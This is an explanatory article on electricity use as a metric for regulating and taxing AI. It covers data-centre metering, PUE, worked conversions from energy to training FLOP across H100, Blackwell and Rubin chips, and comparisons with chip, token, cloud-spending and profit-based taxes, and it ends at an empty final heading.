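# Electricity use as a measure of AI scale, and how to meter it

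## What does it mean to measure AI by its electricity use?

Large-scale artificial intelligence (AI) runs in data centres, buildings that house thousands of networked computers. It uses electricity for both training (building a model from data) and inference (running the finished model for users). Electricity use is one measure of how much AI a company does. A regulator could also count the company's chips, estimate how many calculations they perform, or look at its revenue. Electricity use has the practical advantage that utilities already meter and bill for it, under rules much older than the AI industry.

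An electricity meter helps measure *resource command*, the amount of chips, buildings and electricity that one organisation directs to AI. The term covers only physical inputs, so two companies with equal resource command can have models of very different ability, and one may leave much of its hardware idle.

### Why a government might want the measure

At its simplest, measuring AI by its electricity use provides statistics for grid planners, who have to decide on power lines and plants years ahead and need to know how much load to expect. Yet *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that technology companies face few requirements, if any, to disclose the energy behind their models in a form that outsiders could compare or verify. The European Union is a partial exception, since its energy efficiency directive includes total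 energy consumption among the indicators for large data centres.

A government might also tax AI, or charge for it, in proportion to its scale. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers an excise tax on data centres' electricity and water use alongside two alternatives: a tax on AI services by the token (the small unit of text that models process) and a tax on purchases of computing time. Kravcenko, in *As the US debates taxing AI, why should Latvia care?*, describes kilowatt-hours as measurable and linked to real costs such as pressure on the grid and on local electricity prices. His example is Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed energy excise. These costs are the same whether a megawatt-hour goes to video streaming or to a language model, so *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* allows that a tax aimed at resource use could cover all data-centre activity. A tax aimed at AI itself needs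 some way to distinguish AI from other data-centre activity.

Electricity use could also set reporting thresholds. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, points out that lawmakers already use amounts of computation as a stand-in for a model's capability and risk, as in the EU AI Act and President Biden's Executive Order 14110. An electricity threshold would apply to sites or companies instead of models, and operators above a set number of megawatts would have to register or report. Finally, if states or companies agreed to limit AI computing, inspectors could compare the power flowing into a site with the power its declared activity should need.

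### From the generator to the chip

Usually, a power plant feeds the public grid, and high-voltage lines carry the electricity to the data centre's connection. There it passes through the *revenue meter*, the certified meter the utility uses for billing. Transformers then lower the voltage. The current next passes through or alongside an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries that powers the computers during an outage until backup generators start. From there, one branch feeds the racks of computers and another feeds the pumps, chillers and fans that cool them. Inside the racks, more equipment converts alternating current to direct current and lowers the voltage again to a level the chips can use.

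Each conversion step between the grid and the chip turns some electricity into heat. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, expects new AI data centres to shift towards 800-volt direct current, partly because this removes conversion steps (IEA, 2026, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*). Nearly all the electricity that reaches the chips also becomes heat, so cooling is usually the largest use of electricity after the computers themselves.

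According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, servers typically use around 60% of a modern data centre's electricity, storage about 5% and network equipment up to 5%. Cooling ranges from about 7% at efficient "hyperscale" sites, the very large ones that cloud companies run, to more than 30% at inefficient corporate ones. Tanner and colleagues put the servers' share closer to 75% at large sites optimised for AI.

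Servers, storage and network equipment make up the *IT load*. Dividing a facility's total electricity by its IT load gives its *power usage effectiveness*, or PUE. A facility with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0. In an article for SIGARCH, a computer-architecture society, computer scientist Babak Falsafi cites values below 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and below 1.4 for multinational firms that rent out server space.

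PUE measures the efficiency of the building, and Falsafi criticizes the weight the industry puts on it. Idle servers draw power, all of which counts as IT load. The ratio improves when the equipment uses more electricity for the same job. Fans inside the servers use 5 to 15% of server power, and this also counts as IT load even though it goes to cooling. IT load is therefore a closer measure of AI work than the total at the revenue meter, but still an imperfect one.

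Many new sites depart from this path. A generator on the customer's side of the revenue meter is *behind the meter*, so the utility neither measures nor bills the power it supplies to the racks. If a data centre uses 100 megawatts (MW) and generates 40 MW of that with its own gas turbines, the revenue meter registers 60 MW, and an estimate based on the bill will understate the site's power use by 40%.

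A *co-located load* is a data centre that takes power from a plant at the same site or next door. The usual example is Amazon's campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear station in Pennsylvania. Tanner and colleagues say Amazon bought the campus for $650 million. Whether such a load sits behind a meter depends on the wiring and the contract. An *off-grid* data centre has no working connection to the public grid and gets all its power from dedicated generation, so no utility has a reason to install a revenue meter there.

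A *colocation* data centre, not to be confused with a co-located load, is a building whose owner rents space to several tenants. One revenue meter there may cover a dozen companies, but resource command belongs to a single organisation, so somebody has to divide the reading among the tenants.

### Power, energy and a worked year

*Power* is the rate of electricity use at a moment, in megawatts (MW). *Energy* is the total used over time, in megawatt-hours (MWh). In AI, power can change sharply with little effect on total energy use, because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. New Power's *Data centres need batteries, UPS and capacitors to stop load swings* relays an IEA example in which one block of a data centre, while training AI, went from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. That jump is a serious event for the grid operator, but it involves very little energy. If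 the climb was even, the block used about 1.25 kilowatt-hours during it, which is roughly what an average American household uses in an hour and too little to notice on the data centre's monthly bill.

For a steady load the arithmetic is simple. Take a facility that draws 100 MW all year, enough for about 80,000 American homes by the reckoning of the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). A year has 8,760 hours, so

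100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876,000 MWh, or 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

If the PUE is 1.2, the IT equipment receives 876 ÷ 1.2 = 730 GWh. The remaining 146 GWh go to cooling, conversion losses, lighting and the like. Falsafi's figures suggest also deducting the energy used by server fans, which would be between 37 and 110 GWh of the 730 if servers made up the whole IT load.

The result depends on what "100 MW" covers, which here is the whole facility. Some industry counts cover only IT load, including one cited by the Congressional Research Service that put North American data centres under construction at the end of 2024 at 6,350 MW. A site with 100 MW of IT load and the same PUE draws 120 MW and uses about 1,051 GWh a year. At that PUE, a 100 MW legal threshold is ambiguous by a fifth unless the law specifies where to measure.

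### Capacity and consumption

The 876 GWh figure is also correct only if the facility runs at full load day and night. Three figures for the same site can differ a good deal. *Nameplate capacity* is the most that the installed or planned equipment can draw or, for a generator, produce. *Contracted capacity* is the most that the utility has agreed to deliver. *Actual consumption* is the electricity that passes through the meter. If the 100 MW facility averages 60 MW over the year, it consumes about 526 GWh, although its nameplate and contracted capacities are unchanged.

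Nameplate figures overstate capacity most when they describe plans. The IEA studied 21 very large American AI sites with nameplate capacities of 600 MW to 5,000 MW each. Even at 600 MW each, the plans would total 12,600 MW. Based on completed floor space, the agency estimated that a little over 6,000 MW existed by early 2026. Counting generators can also overstate a site's size. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* finds that a data centre relying on its own gas plant has to build 30 to 70% extra generation to cover breakdowns and swings in load. The turbines at a 100 MW site would therefore add up to 130 to 170 MW.

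Contracted capacity overstates use because operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and, according to the IEA, often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first. Requests for connection, which come before any contract, are an even less reliable guide to use. In Texas, the queue of large customers waiting to connect, mostly data centres, grew from about 63 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. The highest total demand ever recorded on the Texas grid is 85 GW. The IEA warns that some of these requests may be speculative.

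Each policy use needs a different figure. National energy statistics need consumption, while grid planners also need peak power and contracts. For a tax, the choice depends on what the tax should fall on. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht borrows from the economists Korinek and Lockwood a distinction between taxing a stock and taxing a flow. A tax on the stock falls on the chips and data centres themselves, and Albrecht, who opposes compute taxes, regards it as basically a tax on capital. A charge per megawatt of capacity is a tax of this kind, due even if the servers sit idle. A tax on the flow falls on use, so a charge per megawatt-hour shrinks when the owner turns machines off.

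Reporting thresholds work better when they are based on capacity. A regulator can learn a site's nameplate or contracted capacity before the site opens, and that figure does not fall below the threshold in a month when the site uses less electricity. Contracted capacity is probably the safer basis, since two parties have signed the contract and the customer usually pays for the capacity. Off-grid sites have no such contract, so a regulator has to use the equipment's nameplate capacity.

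Checking compliance with an agreement on computing requires figures for both electrical capacity and electricity consumption. Capacity limits what a site could do, and consumption shows what it did if the readings are frequent enough. A yearly total cannot distinguish a facility that runs at 100 MW for 36.5 days and then shuts down from one that runs at 10 MW all year, because both use 87,600 MWh. The first might be doing a large training run, since training a leading model can keep thousands of chips busy for weeks or months, while the second might be running a modest service for customers.

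### How much electricity, and how much of it is AI

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, thousands of gigawatt-hours) in 2025, according to the IEA, or as much as about 550 facilities like the one in the example would use in a year. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* gives world electricity consumption that year as 28,600 TWh, so data centres used about 1.7% of the total.

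In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the IEA projects that data centres will use about 1,000 TWh of electricity by 2030, double the current level (reported in Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) attributes the figure to the agency's Stated Policies Scenario. An IEA report from earlier that year projected 950 TWh for 2030, but under a different scenario, so the agency has not necessarily revised its projection.

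The IEA estimates these totals mainly from the number of servers that manufacturers ship, not from meter readings, and national figures are open to dispute. The totals still allow a rough comparison of capacity and consumption. Using 485 TWh over a year means an average draw of 55 GW. The agency's comparisons imply that cloud companies' largest sites and colocation centres alone have a capacity of around 80 GW. On those numbers, the average data centre runs at no more than about 70% of capacity, so multiplying the world's capacity by the 8,760 hours in a year would greatly overstate consumption.

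AI accounts for only part of data centres' electricity use. The IEA classes a data centre as "AI-focused" if it has large numbers of servers with accelerators, the specialised chips on which developers train and run models. Electricity use at these sites grew 50% in 2025, against 17% for all data centres. They use about 465 TWh in 2030 in the projection that puts all data centres at 950 TWh. That is more than three times their 2025 level, so they used less than 155 TWh in 2025, under a third of that year's total.

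However, the definition classifies buildings rather than the work done in them. An AI-focused site can run other jobs, and an ordinary cloud data centre can run a lot of AI. In 2024 the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that AI used 10 to 20% of data-centre energy in the United States. The Congressional Research Service repeats this figure, but it is now old for such a fast-growing industry. Existing standards offer little help. Tanner and colleagues note that the ISO/IEC 30134 series, the international standards for PUE and similar indicators, does not distinguish AI from other computing. A working group of the engineering association IEEE is drafting a standard that would. Until such a standard is in use, the meter reading at a mixed data centre gives only an upper limit on its AI electricity use.

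Using electricity as the measure therefore raises three separate questions. Does electricity use track the scale of AI, given that chips differ in efficiency and many data centres also do other work? Can an authority meter it, including at a site beside a nuclear plant or one with no grid connection? Should what a company pays depend on the source of its electricity, so that a megawatt-hour from a new wind farm costs less than one from a gas turbine?

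## How much computing does a kilowatt-hour buy?

On Nvidia's H100, for several years the standard chip for training large models, a kilowatt-hour buys a little under 10¹⁸ (a billion billion) floating-point operations, or FLOP, the single additions and multiplications that make up AI computation. On a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2026, the same kilowatt-hour can buy about fourteen times as many. Both figures come from one identity:

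computation = metered energy × AI share ÷ PUE × peak FLOP per joule of IT energy × utilisation

Multiplying by the AI share removes the electricity used for other work, and dividing by PUE removes cooling and other overhead. The peak figure converts the remaining energy into the operations the chips could perform at top speed. Utilisation is the share of that top speed the workload reached.

### The five factors

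Metered energy is the most accurately known of the five, at least where a certified meter exists. Researchers without readings have to multiply a site's capacity by an assumed load. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, did this for 403 very large American sites. They considered average loads of 48 to 70% of capacity, so their estimate of annual consumption ranges from 68 to 99 TWh.

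The AI share is close to one in a building that a developer has filled with accelerators, but it could be almost any fraction at a general cloud site. Only the operator can observe it directly, because the operator's scheduling software assigns jobs to machines.

PUE at large AI sites is roughly 1.1 to 1.4. The operator measures it, and a regulator can check it by requiring a second meter on the supply to the IT equipment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses 1.4 for a site at peak operation, so its figure is better suited to sizing a grid connection than to converting a year's energy use into computing.

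Peak FLOP per joule is the chip's maximum speed, which manufacturers publish, divided by the power needed for the chip and its share of the equipment around it. An H100 is rated at 700 watts (W), but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the server at 1,275 W per H100 and adds 14% for network switches and other equipment outside the server, for a total of about 1,453 W. Including this equipment lowers the H100's peak from 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule to about 0.7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule of IT energy. A regulator who knows which chips are in the building can look up all these figures.

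However, power ratings are maximums, and Epoch AI cautions that actual draw varies with the workload. If the equipment averages 80% of its rating, the same metered energy runs 25% more chips than the ratings imply. At the same utilisation, a calculation from the ratings would then understate the computation by 20%.

Utilisation, the share of its peak rate that a chip achieves, is the hardest factor to see from outside. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and large training runs typically reach roughly 30 to 50% of the peak rate. Operators can log this figure, but many logs instead record the share of time a chip is busy. A chip can be busy all day and still perform only 40% of the operations its data sheet lists. Falsafi's SIGARCH article cites "GPU utilization below 50%" in deep-learning work at Microsoft (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is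 the most common kind of accelerator).

Idle chips also draw power, so energy use does not fall in proportion to activity. Even specialists at a national laboratory have to guess at idle power and utilisation. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) project that American data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030. When they assume higher idle power and utilisation for AI servers, the projection rises to 782 TWh, a bigger change than from any other single adjustment they tried.

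### A worked example

Suppose a data centre draws 100 MW for 90 days and does nothing except train one model on H100s.

- Metered energy: 100 MW × 24 hours × 90 days = 216 GWh, or 7.8 × 10¹⁴ joules.
- IT energy, at a PUE of 1.2: 6.5 × 10¹⁴ joules.
- Peak efficiency, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 1,400 W per chip: 7.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule.
- Achieved efficiency, at 40% utilisation: 2.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule.
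- Computation: about 1.85 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Counting chips gives the same answer. The IT equipment receives about 83 MW, enough for 59,500 chips at 1,400 W each. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 7.8 million seconds.

Epoch AI's figures support the round hardware figures used here. For the H100, Epoch AI uses a specification of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which means 0.99 × 10¹⁵ on the 16-bit numbers assumed here. That speed and Epoch AI's 1,453 W give 1.77 × 10²⁶, so 1.8 × 10²⁶ is a fair central figure.

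Epoch AI has also converted a real company's power capacity into chips. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this was equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, based on the mix of chips Nvidia had been selling and the power each type needs. A separate estimate from OpenAI's spending on cloud services is 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000. Overall, the comparison is encouraging for electricity as a measure of hardware, but it does not test the AI share or utilisation.

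### Newer chips and narrower numbers

A chip stores each number in a fixed count of binary digits, or bits. Training with 16-bit numbers was standard when the H100 appeared. Numbers with 8 or 4 bits are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second with the same power, and developers have learned to do much of their training with them.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, has largely displaced the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reports that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, has started shipping to customers. The table below repeats the example for all three generations, with the 216 GWh, the PUE and the 40% utilisation unchanged. GB200 is a common Blackwell system.

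| Chip and number format | IT power per chip | Peak FLOP per second | Computation from 216 GWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1,453 W | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,453 W | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| GB200, 16-bit | 2,090 W | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| GB200, 8-bit | 2,090 W | 5.0 × 10¹⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Rubin, 16-bit | about 3,640 W | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Rubin, 8-bit | about 3,640 W | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 12 × 10²⁶ |
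| Rubin, 4-bit | about 3,640 W | 35 × 10¹⁵ | 25 × 10²⁶ |

The Rubin speeds come from a specification table that the hardware news site Wccftech reproduces. Rubin's power figure is less certain. *Chart of the Day* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, gives 2,300 W for the chip alone, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* describes this as an increase from 1,800 W. Nvidia has not published a power figure for the chip or the rack, according to Spheron, a company that rents out computing. The 3,640 W in the table assumes that Rubin servers have the same proportion of overhead as the latest Blackwell servers. An analyst's estimate of 230 kilowatts (kW) for a rack of 72 chips happens to imply the same number. His lower estimate, 190 kW, would raise the Rubin results by about a fifth.

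The same electricity thus yields between 1.8 × 10²⁶ and 25 × 10²⁶ operations, depending mostly on the number format. Rubin performs no more 16-bit operations per joule than Blackwell, and possibly slightly fewer. Its designers focused the improvement on narrower formats, so it runs 8-bit operations more than four times as fast as 16-bit ones, while the usual ratio is two.

The 4-bit result is probably too high in practice, since some training steps still need wider numbers and memory may not keep pace with the faster arithmetic. But an inspector who knows the chips and not the number format could still misestimate the amount of computing by a factor of several. The number format also matters for rules that count operations directly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Reaching it would take about 122 GWh on H100s with 16-bit numbers, but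 under 9 GWh on Rubin with 4-bit numbers.

### Why a fixed threshold loosens every year

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the number of operations per joule in the best AI chips has doubled about every two years. Suppose a law sets an electricity threshold of 216 GWh because current hardware can perform 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations with that much energy. After five years of 40% annual gains, an operator could perform 5.4 times as much computation without crossing the threshold. To keep the threshold at the same amount of computation, lawmakers would have to cut it by 29% a year, to about 40 GWh by the fifth year.

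Each chip's power draw has risen over the same period. MUFG's chart lists 400 W for the A100 (the H100's predecessor), 700 W for the H100, 1,400 W for the B300 (a recent Blackwell chip) and 2,300 W for Rubin. Server power per chip has grown more slowly, from 813 W for the A100 to 1,944 W for the B300 in Epoch AI's figures, because accelerators now use a larger share of each server's power. An efficiency trend based only on chip ratings will therefore understate the gain.

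Recent chips also show why a law should not fix the rate of improvement in advance. In the about four years from the H100 to Rubin, 8-bit operations per joule of IT energy rose 3.5-fold on the figures in the table, or 37% a year, which is close to the older trend. The 16-bit gain was only 1.6-fold, or about 13% a year.

For companies that serve models to users, tokens may be a better measure of output, and by that measure the gains look even faster. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that, according to Nvidia, Rubin produces about ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the company's Grace Blackwell system. This is a manufacturer's figure for its own product. Faster arithmetic explains only part of the gain, and faster memory and better software presumably account for much of the rest.

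An index could keep a threshold in step with the hardware. Each year an agency would publish the average computation per megawatt-hour of the AI chips in service, and the threshold would change in inverse proportion:

new threshold = old threshold × (old efficiency ÷ new efficiency)

Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply 640 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2024 and 916 a year later, as OpenAI added Blackwell chips. A threshold of 100 GWh would have had to fall to 70 GWh over that year to represent the same amount of computing.

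The agency would have to use one number format throughout, or state how many 4-bit operations count as one 16-bit operation. It could get the inputs from chip sales and published specifications, as Epoch AI does, or use measured results from *MLPerf Power* (2024), a benchmark for the energy efficiency of machine-learning systems of every size up to data-centre clusters. Measured results have the advantage of reflecting the speed a system reaches and the power it draws on a real task.

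An average is also inaccurate for some operators. An operator that keeps its old chips and never uses more electricity would eventually cross the falling threshold without doing any more computing, while one with the newest chips could do more computing than average and stay below the threshold. Basing the calculation on each operator's own chips would solve this, but the regulator would then have to audit chip inventories, which an electricity measure is supposed to make unnecessary. These problems don't arise for a tax meant to charge operators for the resources they command.

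### More capability from the same computation

Even a perfect count of operations would be a poor measure of what the resulting models can do. Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so each year they need less computation to reach a given level of ability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that

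capability = *k* × log(training computation) + *b*

where *k* is the benefit of more computation and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, since all the models in one generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, every year.

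The estimate is very uncertain. Two of the LLaMA generations imply yearly factors of four and five, and the third implies twenty, which Ho and colleagues could not explain. The full range across the three generations is from one (no improvement) to fifty. The method also assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of computation in small and large training runs, which the researchers lacked the data to test.

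If the central estimate is right and chips also become 40% more energy-efficient each year, the electricity needed for a fixed capability falls about eightfold annually. A model that took 216 GWh to train would take 26 GWh a year later and 3 GWh the year after that. An electricity threshold meant to represent a given level of capability would therefore be out of date within months. Capability can also rise while electricity use stays flat. Ho and colleagues calculate that with training computation held constant, better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 points a year on their scale, compared with the 0.55 points a year that leading models actually gain.

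In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer discloses that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were ahead of every earlier model. He writes that outside estimates had typically been too high and that algorithmic progress has contributed more than computation to recent gains. He still regards computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Kaplan considers pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, a flawed metric, but *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as calling it "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute".

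*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, shows how outside estimates can go wrong. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter, had guessed that Anthropic trained one family of Claude models with about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing, but he reduced this to 25,000 after the disclosure. His revised guess assumes 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones and a utilisation of perhaps 40% instead of 60 to 70%, two of the factors that outsiders cannot observe. He also notes that the statement covers "most" Claude models, so the very largest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

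Kaplan's figure also shows that training one model can take only a small share of a company's yearly electricity use. An OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, though Epoch AI uses the memo with some caution because it describes a competitor. If all of that capacity is IT load, running it in full for a day uses about 34 GWh. With the H100 figures in the example, 10²⁶ operations take about 102 GWh of IT energy, or about three days at full capacity. The rest of the year's electricity goes to experiments, other training and serving customers.

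### What one site's reading leaves out

A data centre that uses 216 GWh in three months may have trained a model, answered users' questions or done both, because the same chips can do either job and operators can switch them between the two. Information about how the computing was divided has to come from the operator's own records. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI developers publish how they allocate their computing, with outside evaluators working inside the company to verify the figures.

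Separating AI from other cloud work is difficult even with good information. Epoch AI tries to exclude the parent companies' ordinary business, such as recommending advertisements, from its estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, but concedes that the boundary is not clean. Recommendation systems are a kind of machine learning and often run on accelerators. A separate meter on the rooms that hold accelerators would narrow the range of estimates for AI's share of electricity use. It would still count advertising systems and scientific simulations, and it would miss any AI that runs on ordinary processors elsewhere in the building.

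The holder of the electricity account may also not be the developer using the computing. Virtually all the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to cloud companies, so a ranking of account holders would show Microsoft, Amazon and Google and leave out two of the largest AI developers. Contracts can link the electricity to the developer, but some computing is hard to assign. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on computing that may amount to a quarter of OpenAI's own, and Epoch AI considers it debatable whether to include that in OpenAI's total. Epoch AI also estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10 to 15%.

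A developer can also split one training run among several sites. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes a design for a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, or a little over 800 MW each. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they split runs this way. For now, a very large training run will probably be visible at one grid connection, but a regulator who wants a company's total still has to add up the electricity use of all its sites.

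### When electricity ranks operators correctly

Electricity works best for comparing companies within the same year when they run dedicated AI sites. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 74% as much power capacity as OpenAI, if the memo is right. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, it had roughly 64 to 75% as much computing hardware, after allowing for its different mix of chips. Anthropic's cloud spending for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's, partly because some of its chips may be cheaper and its growth may have come late in the year.

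Electricity use reliably ranks companies by computing only when the differences in use are large compared with the differences in efficiency. The main types of chip in service at the end of 2025 ranged from about 690 H100-equivalents per megawatt for the H100 itself to about 1,210 for the GB200, a factor of 1.8, with Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's chips in between. Differences in utilisation (30 to 50%) and PUE (1.1 to 1.4) contribute further factors of 1.7 and 1.3. If all three favoured the same company, it could do almost four times as much computing per metered kilowatt-hour as its competitor. A fourfold difference in electricity use is therefore nearly conclusive evidence of which company does more computing, while a 20% difference is very weak evidence. Rubin widens the range of chip efficiency, because its 8-bit efficiency is twice the GB200's.

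A cloud company whose sites mix AI with other work may use ten times as much electricity as an AI specialist and still do less AI computing, if AI is a small part of its business. Its total electricity use is therefore not useful for ranking without a reliable estimate of the share used for AI.

Comparisons over time mislead in a more predictable way. OpenAI's power capacity grew 3.2-fold during 2025, from 0.6 to 1.9 GW, while its computing hardware grew about 4.5-fold by Epoch AI's estimate. A government that tracked only power capacity would have underestimated the expansion by about 30%.

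## Why use electricity rather than chips, computation, tokens or profits?

A government that wants to tax or track AI can choose among many measures. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes taxes on data-centre electricity, chips, cloud computing, tokens, and AI companies' revenue and windfall profits. The table compares electricity with five alternatives. An API call is a request that another company's software sends to a model over the internet.

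| Measure | Can an outsider observe it? | Does it cover training and use? | How a company could restructure around it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes, where a certified meter exists | Both | Move data centres to another jurisdiction | Chip efficiency, profits, the split between AI and other work |
| Chips | Partly, from sales and customs records | Both | Buy or install chips abroad | How much the chips run |
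| Training FLOP | No, the developer holds the logs | Training only | Stay just below a threshold | All use of the finished model |
| Tokens or API calls | Partly, but the provider does the counting | Use only | Run models in-house | Training and internal use |
| Cloud spending | Yes, from invoices | Both | Build its own data centres | Computing a company does for itself |
| Profits | Yes, from tax returns | Both, once they make money | Shift profits to low-tax countries | Developers that lose money |

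### Chips and training computation

Chips are physical objects with a sale price. In *Taxing AI to serve public good*, O'Neil (2025) groups them with energy and computing time as the most practical things to tax, and notes that the United States already charges a 15% fee on sales of certain AI chips to China. But a sales tax would collect nothing on chips that companies already own and, like other taxes on a stock, would not depend on how much a new chip runs. Counting chips also treats an H100 and a Rubin as equal. Electricity use reflects at least part of the difference, since the Rubin draws about two and a half times as much power.

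Counting operations measures the work more directly. As Gao, Mittal and colleagues note in *The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (2025), the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But only the developer holds the logs, and a count of training operations leaves out the computing used to answer users. Juliette Faivre and Sarah Cen of Carnegie Mellon University write in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that thresholds on model size or training computation are brittle, because developers can restructure to avoid the cutoff.

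### Tokens, cloud bills and electricity

Of the three taxes that Faivre and Cen compare, a token tax is levied closest to the user. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill for one in August 2026, with a rate linked to unemployment. Faivre and Cen find that a token tax covers the use of finished models but misses most of the upstream training that produces models like GPT and Claude. Companies could also avoid it by moving work to computing that bypasses APIs. In the GPT-4 era, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argued in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* that a proposed tax on API calls would be hard to enforce on companies running their own models. He added that a fixed charge per call would push developers towards longer calls to larger models, to get more from each taxed call.

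Tokens are also hard to count. As *Position* acknowledges, the number of tokens in a sentence depends on its language and on the software that splits it up. Only the provider sees the whole process, so it can misreport the total. *Position* proposes requiring cloud companies to audit the counts. They would first check them from outside, then fall back on a standard charge based on average use, and inspect the provider's systems only as a last resort. A token tax does have one clear advantage, because a country with many AI users and few data centres could collect it, while an electricity tax raises money only where the data centres are.

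A tax on purchases of computing covers both training and running AI models, since developers need computing for both. Its main weakness is that vertically integrated companies could avoid it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing and would pay the tax, while Google could train and run its models in its own data centres without buying computing. Faivre and Cen suggest also taxing companies' use of their own computing. Because that use has no price, the tax would have to be a fixed amount per unit, such as per hour of server time.

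The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would tax data-centre operators' gross receipts at a low single-digit rate. For the largest operators and customers, it would also calculate a minimum from part of the cost of buildings and equipment, plus annual expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, plus a profit markup. The operator would pay tax on its actual receipts or this minimum, whichever was greater. If the costs came to $900 million and the markup to $100 million, an operator that used the whole data centre itself would be taxed as if it had received $1 billion. The minimum covers computing that operators do for themselves, which a tax on receipts alone would miss. But auditors would have to value assets, choose a markup and trace who controls each site, so the proposal loses much of the simplicity of a meter reading.

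An excise on electricity avoids the ownership problem, because a megawatt-hour is the same whether the operator rents out its servers or uses them itself. Faivre and Cen conclude that it has the widest coverage of the three, including training, use and on-site facilities. The data-centre operator initially bears the cost, and may not be the company developing or selling the AI. It can pass the cost on in higher prices, which matters if lawmakers want a particular company to be liable. If they only want to reduce electricity use, higher prices for AI services help because customers will buy less.

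The same breadth means that measuring electricity also counts work that has nothing to do with AI. The Biden administration's budget for fiscal 2024 proposed a 30% tax on electricity for cryptocurrency mining. The tax lawyer Andrew Leahey objected that a power company sees only higher usage, which could equally come from video editing or image generation, and that a tax on AI alone would have the same defect. He recommended taxing all data centres. Faivre and Cen offer the narrower option of taxing all the data-centre activity of any company that markets itself as selling AI. This avoids having to separate AI jobs from other jobs, but it would also tax the company's ordinary cloud business.

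### Profits

Profits show most directly who gains from AI, and tax authorities already audit them. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not yet profitable, so they pay no federal corporate income tax, as Ramzanali points out. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia earn large profits, but they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

Multinational companies can also shift profits to low-tax countries by transferring software and other intangible assets to affiliates there. Data centres are harder to move because they are physical. At a company with several businesses, accountants would have to separate AI profits from those on advertising or office software, which is no easier than separating the electricity used by each.

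### The case for energy

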